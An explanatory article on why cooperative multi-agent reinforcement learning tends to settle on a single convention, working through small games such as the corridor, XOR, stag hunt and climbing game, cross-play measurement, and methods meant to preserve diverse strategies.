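# Why reward-maximising multi-agent reinforcement learning collapses onto a single strategy, and how diversity objectives try to prevent it

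## Joint policies, self-play and the two kinds of collapse

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Many tasks have more than one good solution. Agents that train together usually settle on one, and they can then fail badly with a partner who settled on another. To counter this, researchers have proposed *diversity objectives*, which are training terms or constraints that favour a set of different behaviours over a single one.

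Two people who meet in a narrow corridor face about the smallest task of this kind. They pass if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. If one steps left and the other right, they end up on the same side and block each other. Suppose the pair earns 1 point for passing and 0 for blocking. Together, the rules the two walkers use to choose a side form a *joint policy*, and the total reward the pair collects in one meeting is the *return*.

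A joint policy is a *solution* if neither walker can raise the expected return by changing only their own policy. "Both left" and "both right" are solutions, each with a return of 1. It is also a solution for both walkers to toss a coin, because either side works half the time against a coin-tosser, but the expected return is only 0.5. The corridor favours neither left nor right, so choosing between them is a *convention*, an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions that works only if every partner makes the same one.

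### The task and the objective

The standard model of such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, which may show only part of the world's state. All agents then act at the same time. Their actions together determine how likely each next state is, and the team receives one shared reward. An agent's policy uses its past observations and actions to assign a probability to each possible action. Because the agents choose separately, the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. Such policies are called *independent*.

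Training searches for the joint policy π with the highest expected return J:

π* = argmax J(π), where J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the team's rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over chance in the world and in the agents' choices. Joint policies that tie for the maximum meet this objective equally well, so an algorithm that finds "both left" in the corridor has fully met it. Such ties are common in complicated tasks, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

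Hidden information makes the search much harder. The time needed to solve a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case, which is one reason practical methods work from samples. But ties between optimal joint policies can cause failures even without hidden information. When every agent sees the full state, each can work out all the optimal joint policies and play its part in one of them. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) observe in *OvercookedV2* that the team then fails only if the agents pick joint policies that clash immediately, as can happen in the corridor.

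### How the agents train

*Policy gradient* methods let the agents play with their current policies, then shift the action probabilities to raise expected return. REINFORCE, the simplest version, makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If a walker's partner goes left 60% of the time, the walker gets an average reward of 0.6 for going left and 0.4 for going right, so training raises its probability of going left. The partner then gains more from going left too.

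Returns from single episodes are noisy, so most methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from a given point. They then reinforce an action according to how far the outcome exceeded that estimate. A *centralised critic* uses information from all the agents during training. The critic is not used afterwards, when each agent has to act on its own observations.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much one update can change a policy. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a narrow band around 1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two multi-agent versions. Independent PPO (IPPO) has a critic that sees only one agent's local observation, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) has a centralised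 critic.

Agents with the same kinds of observations and the same available actions often *share parameters*, meaning one network controls them all and learns from all their experience. They can still behave differently, since the network may receive a different observation for each agent.

Many implementations also add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards agents for choosing actions more randomly. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the action probabilities p. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus is usually meant to keep agents exploring, but Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that giving it a much larger weight than is customary can also make separately trained teams agree.

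### Four test environments

Most experiments on this subject use the same few games. One is Overcooked, named after a video game, in which cooks in a small grid kitchen fetch onions and plates, fill pots and deliver soup for a shared reward. In the standard version, each of the two cooks sees the whole kitchen, so the hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints from the others. Yu and colleagues' two-player IPPO teams averaged 24.0 out of a maximum of 25.

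The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge gives each agent one unit in a small battle from the strategy game StarCraft II and measures the share of battles they win. MAPPO reached a median win rate of at least 84% on each of 23 maps with the better of two critic inputs.

In Google Research Football, agents control the players of one team, often in short attacking scenarios against scripted opponents. MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts, depending on the scenario.

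All of these scores come from agents playing with the partners they trained with, so they don't measure how the agents would do with other partners.

### Self-play and cross-play

The return of a team playing with its own training partners is its *self-play return*. To measure how well two separately trained teams fit together, researchers swap members and compute the *cross-play return*. For two-player teams A and B, with A₁ as the first member of A and A₂ as the second, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the definitions in this form:

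SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

The average over both swaps matters when the two positions differ, as they do for cooks who start on opposite sides of a counter. In symmetric tasks one policy can fill both positions, and *ConventionPlay* (2026) accordingly writes the self-play return as J(π, π), a policy π paired with itself. The corridor is symmetric. Take one team that learned to keep left and another that learned to keep right:

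| First walker from | Second walker from the left team | Second walker from the right team |
|---|---|---|
| Left team | 1 | 0 |
| Right team | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play returns and the other cells hold the cross-play returns. The average self-play return is 1 and the average cross-play return is 0, which is the largest gap the task allows. If there were many teams and about half learned each side, two walkers from different teams would pass each other about half the time. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Their robots learn at random to swerve left or right, and then crash in half of their meetings with robots from other training runs.

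A wide gap does not prove that two teams hold clashing conventions. Gessler and colleagues built a guessing game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Whichever button the player presses, a numbered light comes on, and whether its number is odd or even reveals the pet. The second player needs no convention to guess correctly, yet agents from separate self-play runs still failed together because each guesser had learned only the few lights its own partner used. A guesser trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone.

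The same researchers then tested how much of the gap in Overcooked comes from this cause. For each kitchen layout, they trained ten PPO agents in ordinary self-play and another ten that also played only with themselves but started their episodes from situations collected in games between different agents.

| Layout | Self-play return | Cross-play return | Gap | Gap with varied starting situations |
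|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with. In Forced Coordination the change removed nearly all of the gap, so most of the failure there came from unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Overcooked as a whole. That seems somewhat too strong for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. Still, a low cross-play return in Overcooked is weak evidence on its own that two teams learned different strategies.

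### Working with strangers

*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of working well with a partner never met in training, without practising together first. Hu and colleagues introduced it by asking which learning method firms should all adopt if they build self-driving cars separately but need the cars to coordinate. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two players trained separately this way match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever because it is the only one they can both identify.

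The right answer depends on who the strangers are. Treutlein and colleagues contrast zero-shot coordination with *ad hoc teamwork*, where an agent has to work with whatever teammates it is given. If those teammates all come from self-play, the *best response*, meaning the policy with the highest return against them, is to guess one of the nine 1-point levers. They also show that agreeing on a learning method is not always enough, because the method that Hu and colleagues proposed can have several incompatible optima. The corridor is harder still because no option stands out the way the odd lever does. Walkers who share only a learning method can expect 0.5 from a single simultaneous step. To do better, they would need time to watch each other and some experience of both conventions. A varied set of training partners could supply that experience.

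Researchers mostly test for zero-shot coordination by repeating the same training from different random starts and pairing the resulting agents. This is a proxy for pairing agents built by different people, and it may overestimate how well they would coordinate. Wolski and colleagues checked the proxy using 22 implementations of Hu and colleagues' method, which varied in details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule. After they discarded the 11 that played poorly even with themselves, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another. This is reassuring, but it covers only one card game and one method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) treats good results between repeated runs as necessary but not sufficient for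 zero-shot coordination, since human partners may behave like none of the runs.

### One run or many

The word "collapse" covers two different events in this literature, and they call for different remedies.

*Collapse within a run* means that one trained joint policy contains only one of the available solutions. For example, the corridor team that always keeps left has lost "both right", which is just as good. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that which solution a team learns can depend heavily on its random starting parameters, and that independent policies cannot mix the two solutions without sometimes colliding.

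*Collapse across runs* means that repeated training from different random starts keeps reaching the same solution. Collapse within each run does not always lead to it. If the starting policies lean left as often as right, twenty corridor runs will produce around ten left-keeping teams and ten right-keeping teams, so both solutions still appear across the runs even though each run has collapsed onto one. If every starting policy leans slightly left, the updates strengthen that lean each time, and every team keeps left no matter how many runs there are.

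Cross-play returns can hide this second event. Twenty teams that all keep left work together perfectly, with an average cross-play return of 1, even though none of them has met a walker who keeps right. This is a success for designers who control every agent in the corridor, but diversity objectives treat it as a failure to correct, because it doesn't prepare an agent for outsiders or show which strategies a task permits.

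### Different roles and different strategies

In multi-agent learning, "diversity" can also mean that the members of one team do different jobs. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) measures the value of this kind of diversity as the best return of a team free to specialise minus the best return of a team whose members must all divide their effort in the same way. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two contributions, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. Specialists put one unit into each task and earn 1, while identical agents do best by each putting half a unit into each task, which earns 0.5. Specialising gains nothing under some other reward rules, such as one where each task's score is the smaller contribution.

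A team can have varied roles but only one strategy. *R3DM* (2025) describes a StarCraft team in which one unit draws three enemies away while the others split into two groups and attack the weakened force. These are three distinct jobs within a single plan, and a newcomer expecting a different plan could ruin it. In the corridor, by contrast, the two members of each team behave identically, but one team keeps left and the other keeps right, so the teams have different strategies. Collapse concerns this second kind of diversity, among whole-team strategies.

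*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) builds the distinction into its training method for Overcooked. To keep a population of teams from sharing one dominant convention, the method compares each agent with its counterparts in other teams, not with its own teammates. It adds an *intrinsic reward*, separate from the task's reward, equal to −log p̄, where p̄ is the average probability that the agent's counterparts across the population give to the action it took. If nine out of ten corridor teams keep left, a step to the left earns about 0.11 and a step to the right about 2.30, before the method weighs this bonus against the reward for getting past.

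## The XOR game and why independent policies keep one of two equal solutions

The XOR game is similar to the corridor, except that the agents must act differently instead of alike. It is the smallest example that Fu and colleagues analyse. Each of two agents picks action 1 or action 2 without seeing the other's pick, and the pair earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. XOR is short for "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The two solutions that always succeed are (1, 2), where the first agent plays 1 and the second plays 2, and (2, 1).

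Swapping the names of one agent's actions turns this game into the corridor, so everything below about agents with separate policies also applies to the corridor. The games differ only for agents that share a policy.

### How a small difference picks the solution

Let p be the probability that the first agent plays action 1, and q the probability that the second agent does. The pair succeeds with (1, 2), which has probability p(1 − q), or with (2, 1), which has probability (1 − p)q. The expected return is the sum of the two:

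J = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq

The formula becomes simpler if both probabilities are measured from one half. With u = p − ½ and v = q − ½,

J = ½ − 2uv

The return exceeds ½ only when u and v have opposite signs, meaning that the agents favour different actions. At u = v = 0, both agents choose between the actions with equal probability, and the return is ½. This point is a saddle because the return rises if u and v move in opposite directions, falls if they move in the same direction, and stays the same if only one moves.

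If each agent changes its own probability at a rate equal to the slope of J, then u changes at the rate −2v and v at the rate −2u. The difference u − v therefore changes at the rate 2(u − v) and grows exponentially, while the sum u + v changes at the rate −2(u + v) and shrinks exponentially, until the probabilities reach their limits of 0 and 1. Since u − v equals p − q, the agent that starts with the higher probability of action 1 ends up always playing it, and its partner always plays action 2.

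If p = 0.60 and q = 0.55, both agents are initially more likely to choose action 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies u − v by 1.2 and u + v by 0.8.

| Updates | p | q | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second agent reverses its preference only because the first agent's preference was slightly stronger. If the two starting values were swapped, the same updates would lead to (2, 1).

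The small steps matter because if both agents jumped straight to their best response from this start, both would pick action 2, and the return would fall from 0.49 to 0. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that updates that help each agent separately can hurt the team in this way, and proposes updating the agents one after another.

A neural network computes a number for each action, called a logit, and a *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities such as p and q. If each agent in the XOR game has its own pair of logits, small exact updates lead to the same solution as updating p and q directly, though at a different speed. Agents with p = q receive identical updates, so no path can cross from p > q to p < q.

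The same pattern appears in every game with a shared reward, and more generally in *potential games*, where a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own behaviour. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that any equilibrium of such a game where all agents randomise is a saddle point, and gradient training does not stay there. The stable equilibria are those where any agent that deviates alone loses reward, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) extends the saddle result to partly randomised equilibria, except in degenerate cases.

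Every team that finishes training in the XOR game has a self-play return of 1. If the random starting values favour neither solution, half the runs end in each, and the expected cross-play return is 0.5, as in the corridor. If a share f of the runs reaches (1, 2), the expected cross-play return is f² + (1 − f)², which is 0.82 at f = 0.9. Anything that leads more of the runs to one solution, such as unequal rewards, therefore raises the cross-play return but makes the other solution rare.

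### Indifference and miscoordination

If a referee tells the agents to play (1, 2) with probability w and (2, 1) otherwise, the pair earns 1 whatever w is. The return therefore does not favour this coordinated mixture over a single solution, or the reverse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the same for language models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum, whether it uses all of them or always repeats one.

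Independent agents have no referee. Their separate probabilities multiply, which links the chances of the four outcomes:

P(1, 2) × P(2, 1) = P(1, 1) × P(2, 2)

Both sides equal p(1 − p)q(1 − q). If both solutions can occur, the left side is positive, so both kinds of failure can occur too. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the pair plays (1, 2) 81% of the time and (2, 1) 1% of the time, and fails the remaining 18%. To play the two solutions equally often, the agents need p = q, and then they succeed at most half the time.

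A coordinated mixture of the two solutions therefore earns the same return as either one alone, but an uncoordinated mixture earns less. An entropy bonus for each agent rewards randomness without coordinating it, so in the XOR game it pulls the agents back towards the coin toss. With an entropy coefficient above 0.5, using natural logarithms, tossing coins becomes the best policy under the combined objective, even though it earns only half the available reward. Lochab and colleagues saw a similar drawback in a small test with a single policy, where stronger entropy bonuses kept several correct answers in use but also moved probability onto wrong ones.

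To mix the solutions without failing, the agents need some link between their choices. One agent could see the other's action before choosing, or both could see the same random code.

### Whether sampling noise forces a choice

Even a policy that can represent both solutions might lose one during training. We can isolate the effect of noise by considering a single decision-maker that chooses only between (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both actions earn 1, so the exact policy gradient is zero and leaves any mixture unchanged. REINFORCE, however, estimates the gradient from sampled actions.

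Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the update in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. After a reward of 1, the sampled action's logit rises by η(1 − π), where η is the learning rate and π is the action's current probability. Every other action's logit falls by η times its own probability. With two equally likely actions and η = 0.1, one sample raises the sampled action's logit by 0.05 and lowers the other's by 0.05, so their probabilities become about 0.525 and 0.475. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes the same effect in language-model training, where the average update keeps equally rewarded tokens equally likely, but a single rewarded sample makes the sampled token more likely than the others.

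This broken tie does not tend to grow. If the first action has probability π, the difference between the two logits rises by 2η(1 − π) with probability π and falls by 2ηπ with probability 1 − π, so its average change is zero. A process with bounded steps and zero average change either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The logit difference cannot settle, because its steps do not shrink to zero at any finite value. The policy therefore comes arbitrarily close to each solution in turn, without staying near either permanently.

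The swings take longer and longer because a policy that gives one action nearly all the probability rarely samples the other. A run that stops after very many updates will usually stop near one solution. Noise can make a trained policy look as if it has settled on that solution, even though further training would eventually switch it to the other.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves in general that this algorithm never ends up sampling one action forever. It also proves that the algorithm converges to the best action, as Mei and colleagues do, but both proofs assume that no two actions have the same average reward. The paper leaves the case with ties open.

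The size of the noise depends on the *baseline*, the value that training subtracts from each reward, often a critic's estimate. If the baseline is 1 here, every sampled reward matches it and the policy doesn't change. In experiments with three actions, *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that lower baselines made an agent more likely to repeat its earlier choices, while higher ones made it more likely to try other actions.

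Putting the losing actions back creates a real pull towards one solution. For a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the probabilities of two outcomes i and j change relative to each other:

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's current average reward. If i and j are equally good, the right side becomes (pᵢ − pⱼ)a. As long as the policy sometimes loses, a is positive for winning outcomes, so the more likely of two solutions pulls further ahead. In the same idealised setting, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the solution with the highest starting probability eventually ends up with all of the probability. Sinha and colleagues call collapse unavoidable, but their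 equation shows that the effect weakens as losses become rare and a approaches zero. A training run of ordinary length may therefore stop with the mixture only partly collapsed.

Lochab and colleagues tested noise and this pull together, with a policy choosing among 20 outputs of which 3 were correct. When the correct outputs started with equal probabilities, one came to dominate in every run. Across the five runs, one output dominated three times and the other two once each. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 : 1.2 : 1, the likeliest output dominated every time, and by the end of those runs the entropy among the correct outputs had fallen to about a third of its maximum. Noise mattered most when the correct outputs started equal, and the gradient then enlarged any difference between them.

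Other training rules behave differently. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) analysed GRPO, the language-model training method that Lochab and colleagues used, and concluded that its average update preserves the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers, so only noise erodes them. Their result differs from Lochab and colleagues' because their model of the updates does not give likelier answers larger logit changes. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) finds, by contrast, that a single agent with a critic and a simple linear policy tends towards the more random of its optimal policies.

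Independent agents in the XOR game collapse for a simpler reason. Once any noise moves them off the line p = q, the gradient of the return pushes p and q further apart.

### More agents and more solutions

Fu and colleagues extend the XOR game to n agents with n actions each. In this *permutation game*, the team earns 1 if all the agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. There are n! solutions, one for each way of assigning the actions to the agents.

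Suppose independent agents always succeed. No two of them can then give positive probability to the same action, because they would sometimes choose it together and fail. Each agent therefore needs a set of actions that no other agent uses. With n agents and only n actions, each set contains exactly one action, so every agent is deterministic and the joint policy has an entropy of 0. Fu and colleagues reach the same result, but their printed proof has errors in its indices.

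An *auto-regressive policy* avoids the restriction by letting the agents choose in sequence. Each agent sees the earlier choices, so the joint probability for two agents becomes π(a₁)π(a₂ | a₁) instead of π(a₁)π(a₂). In the permutation game, the first agent can choose evenly among n actions, the second among the remaining n − 1, and so on. Every solution then has probability 1/n!, and the entropy is log(n!), the maximum for a policy that never fails.

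With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions win. Fu and colleagues trained independent and auto-regressive policies three times each. The independent policies always converged to a single solution with zero entropy, while the auto-regressive policies kept many. Over 1,000 test episodes, the auto-regressive policy from one trial used all 24 winning combinations, while its independent counterpart used one.

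### Shared policies and decomposed values

If two agents use the same policy and nothing distinguishes them, then p = q and the XOR return becomes J = 2p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.5 at p = ½. Training one shared policy therefore keeps the agents on the line p = q, which leads to the saddle. The same restriction does no harm in the corridor, because the agents need to act alike.

The loss from sharing parameters grows quickly with the number of agents. The best shared policy in the permutation game chooses evenly among all n actions and succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 0.5 for two agents, about 0.09 for four and 0.0024 for eight. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that this loss can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

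*Value decomposition* methods run into a different problem. They estimate a Q-value, the expected return after a given action. They build the Q-value of a joint action from separate Q-values for each agent, so that the team finds its best joint action when each agent picks its own highest-valued action.

Fu and colleagues prove that no such function can match the XOR payoffs, which require (1, 2) and (2, 1) to tie for best. If the first agent values action 1 above action 2, every best joint action must have it play 1, which rules out (2, 1). Any other strict preference by either agent also rules out one of the two solutions. If neither agent has a preference, all four combinations tie, including the two that earn nothing. The simplest method, VDN, adds the agents' values. When the four payoffs are weighted equally, its closest fit is 0.5 for every combination, which gives neither agent a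 reason to prefer an action.

More flexible versions have the same limit. *QMIX* (2018) introduced one of the best-known versions and states that it cannot exactly represent values when an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time.

A method can still find a solution without representing all the payoffs. In one test, Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and a newer method, QPLEX, on their own mostly greedy play instead of on evenly sampled joint actions. All three learned a value close to 1 for one of the two solutions, although their estimates for other joint actions could be badly wrong. In practice, as with policy gradients, the agents in this small game could play one solution but had lost the other.

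### The Bridge game and the price of seeing a partner's action

Value decomposition did worse in Bridge, a version of the XOR game that unfolds over time. Two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow bridge and must each reach the other's starting point. They cannot occupy the same square or swap places, so one has to step aside while the other crosses. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. It doesn't matter who waits, but if both enter the bridge they block each other, and if both wait they lose time.

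| Method | Average return over three runs |
|---|---|
| QPLEX | −1.48 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| One shared policy | −0.64 |
| Shared policy with an agent label | −0.48 |
| Separate policies | −0.48 |
| Best possible | −0.48 |

The agents' observations are the same at both ends of the bridge, so a shared network gives both agents the same action probabilities when they face each other. Adding each agent's identity number to the input was enough to reach the best possible return. Sharing a network was therefore a problem only because the network had no way to tell the agents apart.

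Labels also helped in StarCraft. On a map with five units against six, the median win rate was 89% with labels, 35% without them, and 44% with separate networks. Fu and colleagues attribute the separate networks' weak results with larger teams to the number of parameters. Each separate network also learns from less data.

The separate policies in Bridge always sent the same agent across first. When both agents stood at the ends of the bridge, their policy entropy was 0.01. An auto-regressive policy reached 0.74, slightly above the 0.69 of an even choice between two actions. Its first agent sometimes crossed and sometimes stepped aside, and the second responded accordingly.

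Auto-regressive policies can represent both solutions, but keeping both also depended on how the policies were trained. Fu and colleagues used a training step that updates the choices of the first agent alone, then those of the first two together, and so on through the team. When they removed it, the entropy fell to 0.02. Their auto-regressive policies also had an entropy coefficient of 0.05, against 0.01 for the other policy-gradient methods, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.01 does not measure the effect of the representation alone. Even with the larger coefficient, the independent agents could not have kept both solutions, because they cannot mix them without sometimes blocking each other.

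Auto-regressive policies require agents to communicate their actions before their partners choose, which the standard Dec-POMDP setting does not allow. They also train more slowly than independent policies, especially in games with many agents. But they let agents coordinate very closely. On one StarCraft map, two marines learned a tactic that Fu and colleagues never saw from their independent policies. The marines stood still and took turns shooting, so their single enemy kept turning from one to the other and reached neither.

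Communication can also help agents work with unfamiliar partners. In the XOR game, an agent that sees its partner's action can choose the other one, whichever team the partner came from. But it learns to respond to both actions only if its training partner uses both, as with the guesser in the cat-and-dog game.

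## Stag hunt and why repeated runs reach the same solution

Anyone who wants both solutions of the XOR game can train again. If the starting values favour neither solution, the chance that ten runs all miss a given solution is about one in a thousand. A solution's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting values from which training reaches it, and restarting works here because the two basins are the same size.

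If a solution's basin contains a fraction s of the starting points, N independent runs will all miss it with probability (1 − s)^N. A solution with a high return can still have a tiny basin, which makes it impractical to find by restarting.

### A better solution with a small basin

Stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters are tracking a stag, which they can only catch together, when a hare appears. Each must decide whether to stay with the stag or grab the hare. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, give each hunter these rewards:

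| | Partner hunts stag | Partner takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | a = 4 | c, between −5 and −100 |
| Take hare | b = 3 | d = 1 |

Unlike in the corridor, each agent in this game has its own reward, so a solution, or Nash equilibrium, depends on the agents' individual rewards. "Both stag" and "both hare" are solutions. Both hunters prefer "both stag", which gives each of them a reward of 4 instead of 1, but hunting stag is risky because a hunter may end up doing it alone.

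Let q be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns aq + c(1 − q) on average, and taking the hare earns bq + d(1 − q). Stag is the better choice when

(a − b)q > (d − c)(1 − q)

With e = (a − b)/(d − c), this becomes q > 1/(1 + e). At c = −5, e is 1/6 and the threshold is 6/7, so a hunter should go for the stag only if the partner does more than about 86% of the time.

Policy gradient raises an agent's probability of hunting stag only while its partner's probability is above this threshold. If both agents start below it, both probabilities fall and the pair ends up hunting hare. The pair can therefore reach stag only if at least one agent starts above the threshold. When the two starting probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 1/(1 + e)², which is Tang and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of reaching stag.

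The bound is loose because it counts every start with one agent above the threshold and one below. For small exact updates of the probabilities, the method used for the XOR game gives the actual boundary. Each agent's distance from the threshold changes in proportion to the other's, so the sum of the distances grows and their difference shrinks. The pair reaches stag only if the two starting probabilities add up to more than twice the threshold, which happens with probability 2e²/(1 + e)².

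| Penalty c | Threshold | Upper bound on reaching stag | Chance with small exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

At c = −100, there is about an 80% chance that all of 1,000 restarts would end at hare. Neural networks may reach stag even less often, since they usually start with all actions about equally likely, which puts both agents far below any of these thresholds. Tang and colleagues ran PPO ten times at each penalty and found that it rarely reached stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

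Hare is a reasonable choice for an agent with an unreliable partner. At c = −100, even a partner who hunts stag 99% of the time is slightly too unreliable for stag to be the better choice. But the partner is unreliable only because it is still learning, and the agents stop hunting stag before either becomes reliable.

### Changing the learning rule

Changing the learning rule may not help. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, point out that many rules have identical basins in symmetric games with two actions. But they also construct three-action games in which the basins of two standard rules barely overlap.

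Random mistakes also favour the safe solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses a milder stag hunt, where the two solutions are worth 4 and 3. The agents choose the better reply most of the time and err occasionally. As the errors become rare, the pair spends 99.995% of its time at the safe solution, which is worth 3. Longer training does not change this, because the safe solution is harder to leave by mistake.

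Other methods steer the updates deliberately. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) let each agent account for how its current policy will affect its partner's next updates. In a stag hunt run from a grid of 441 starting points, this enlarged the stag basin from 27.0% to 42.6% of the grid. The correction also moves the points where learning settles, so they recommend phasing it out once the agents are in the right basin.

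*Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rescales and redirects the updates, which leaves every equilibrium where it was. The method selects the better solution in a stag hunt, but it needs the location of both solutions in advance, so it can't discover a strategy that nobody has seen. The paper's analysis also implies that when all agents have the same reward, such rescaling can change the size of a basin but can't stop a stable solution from attracting the starting points closest to it.

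### The same trap with a shared reward

The problem also occurs when agents share a reward, although it is milder if there are only two actions. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents earn K if both play 1, nothing if both play 0, and −P if they differ. "Both 0" is a solution because an agent that deviates alone gets −P instead of nothing. But the threshold for playing 1 is P/(K + 2P), which stays below one half however large the penalty is. More than half of uniformly drawn starting points therefore lead to the better solution, and a few restarts will find it.

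With a third action, a shared reward can produce the full trap. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the climbing game, in which both agents receive the amount shown:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best pair of actions is (a0, b0), but early in training each agent's partner acts almost at random. Against an evenly random partner, the first agent averages −6.3 for a0, −7.7 for a1 and 3.7 for a2. The second averages −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2. Both therefore drift to their last action, (a2, b2), and earn 5. The second agent then finds that it earns 6 by playing b1 against a2. Once it has switched to b1, the first agent finds that it earns 7 by playing a1.

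The climb ends at 7 because, to reach 11, one agent would have to move first and take −30. Claus and Boutilier's agents made exactly this climb, from (a2, b2) through (a2, b1) to (a1, b1), and stayed there.

Some agents learned Q-values only for their own actions. Others observed their partners and learned a value for every pair of actions, but this made little difference. An agent can learn that (a0, b0) gives a reward of 11 and still avoid a0 because it predicts that its partner will play b1.

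Researchers call this failure *relative overgeneralisation*. An action looks bad on average because most of the partner's current actions don't fit it. Collecting more data does not solve the problem. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) notes that if the expected gradient points to the worse solution, agents will go there even without sampling error. Its experiments rescale the rewards of some games so that the gradient points to the better solution.

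One remedy is to make the agents optimistic. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) studies agents that ignore low rewards that a partner's mismatched action may have caused. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a similar bias to policy gradients.

Optimistic agents, which judge each action by its best possible outcome, have trouble coordinating when several solutions tie for best. Claus and Boutilier tested this in a second game with two solutions worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty of −10 if the agents chose actions from different good solutions. The optimistic agents did badly because they could not agree on which good solution to play. Agents that also weighed how likely their partner was to cooperate reached one of the good solutions every time.

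The trap also disappears when agents are no longer uncertain about their partner. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the agents' policies are short programs that partners can read, and in one run of the climbing game both programs committed to the 11-point pair.

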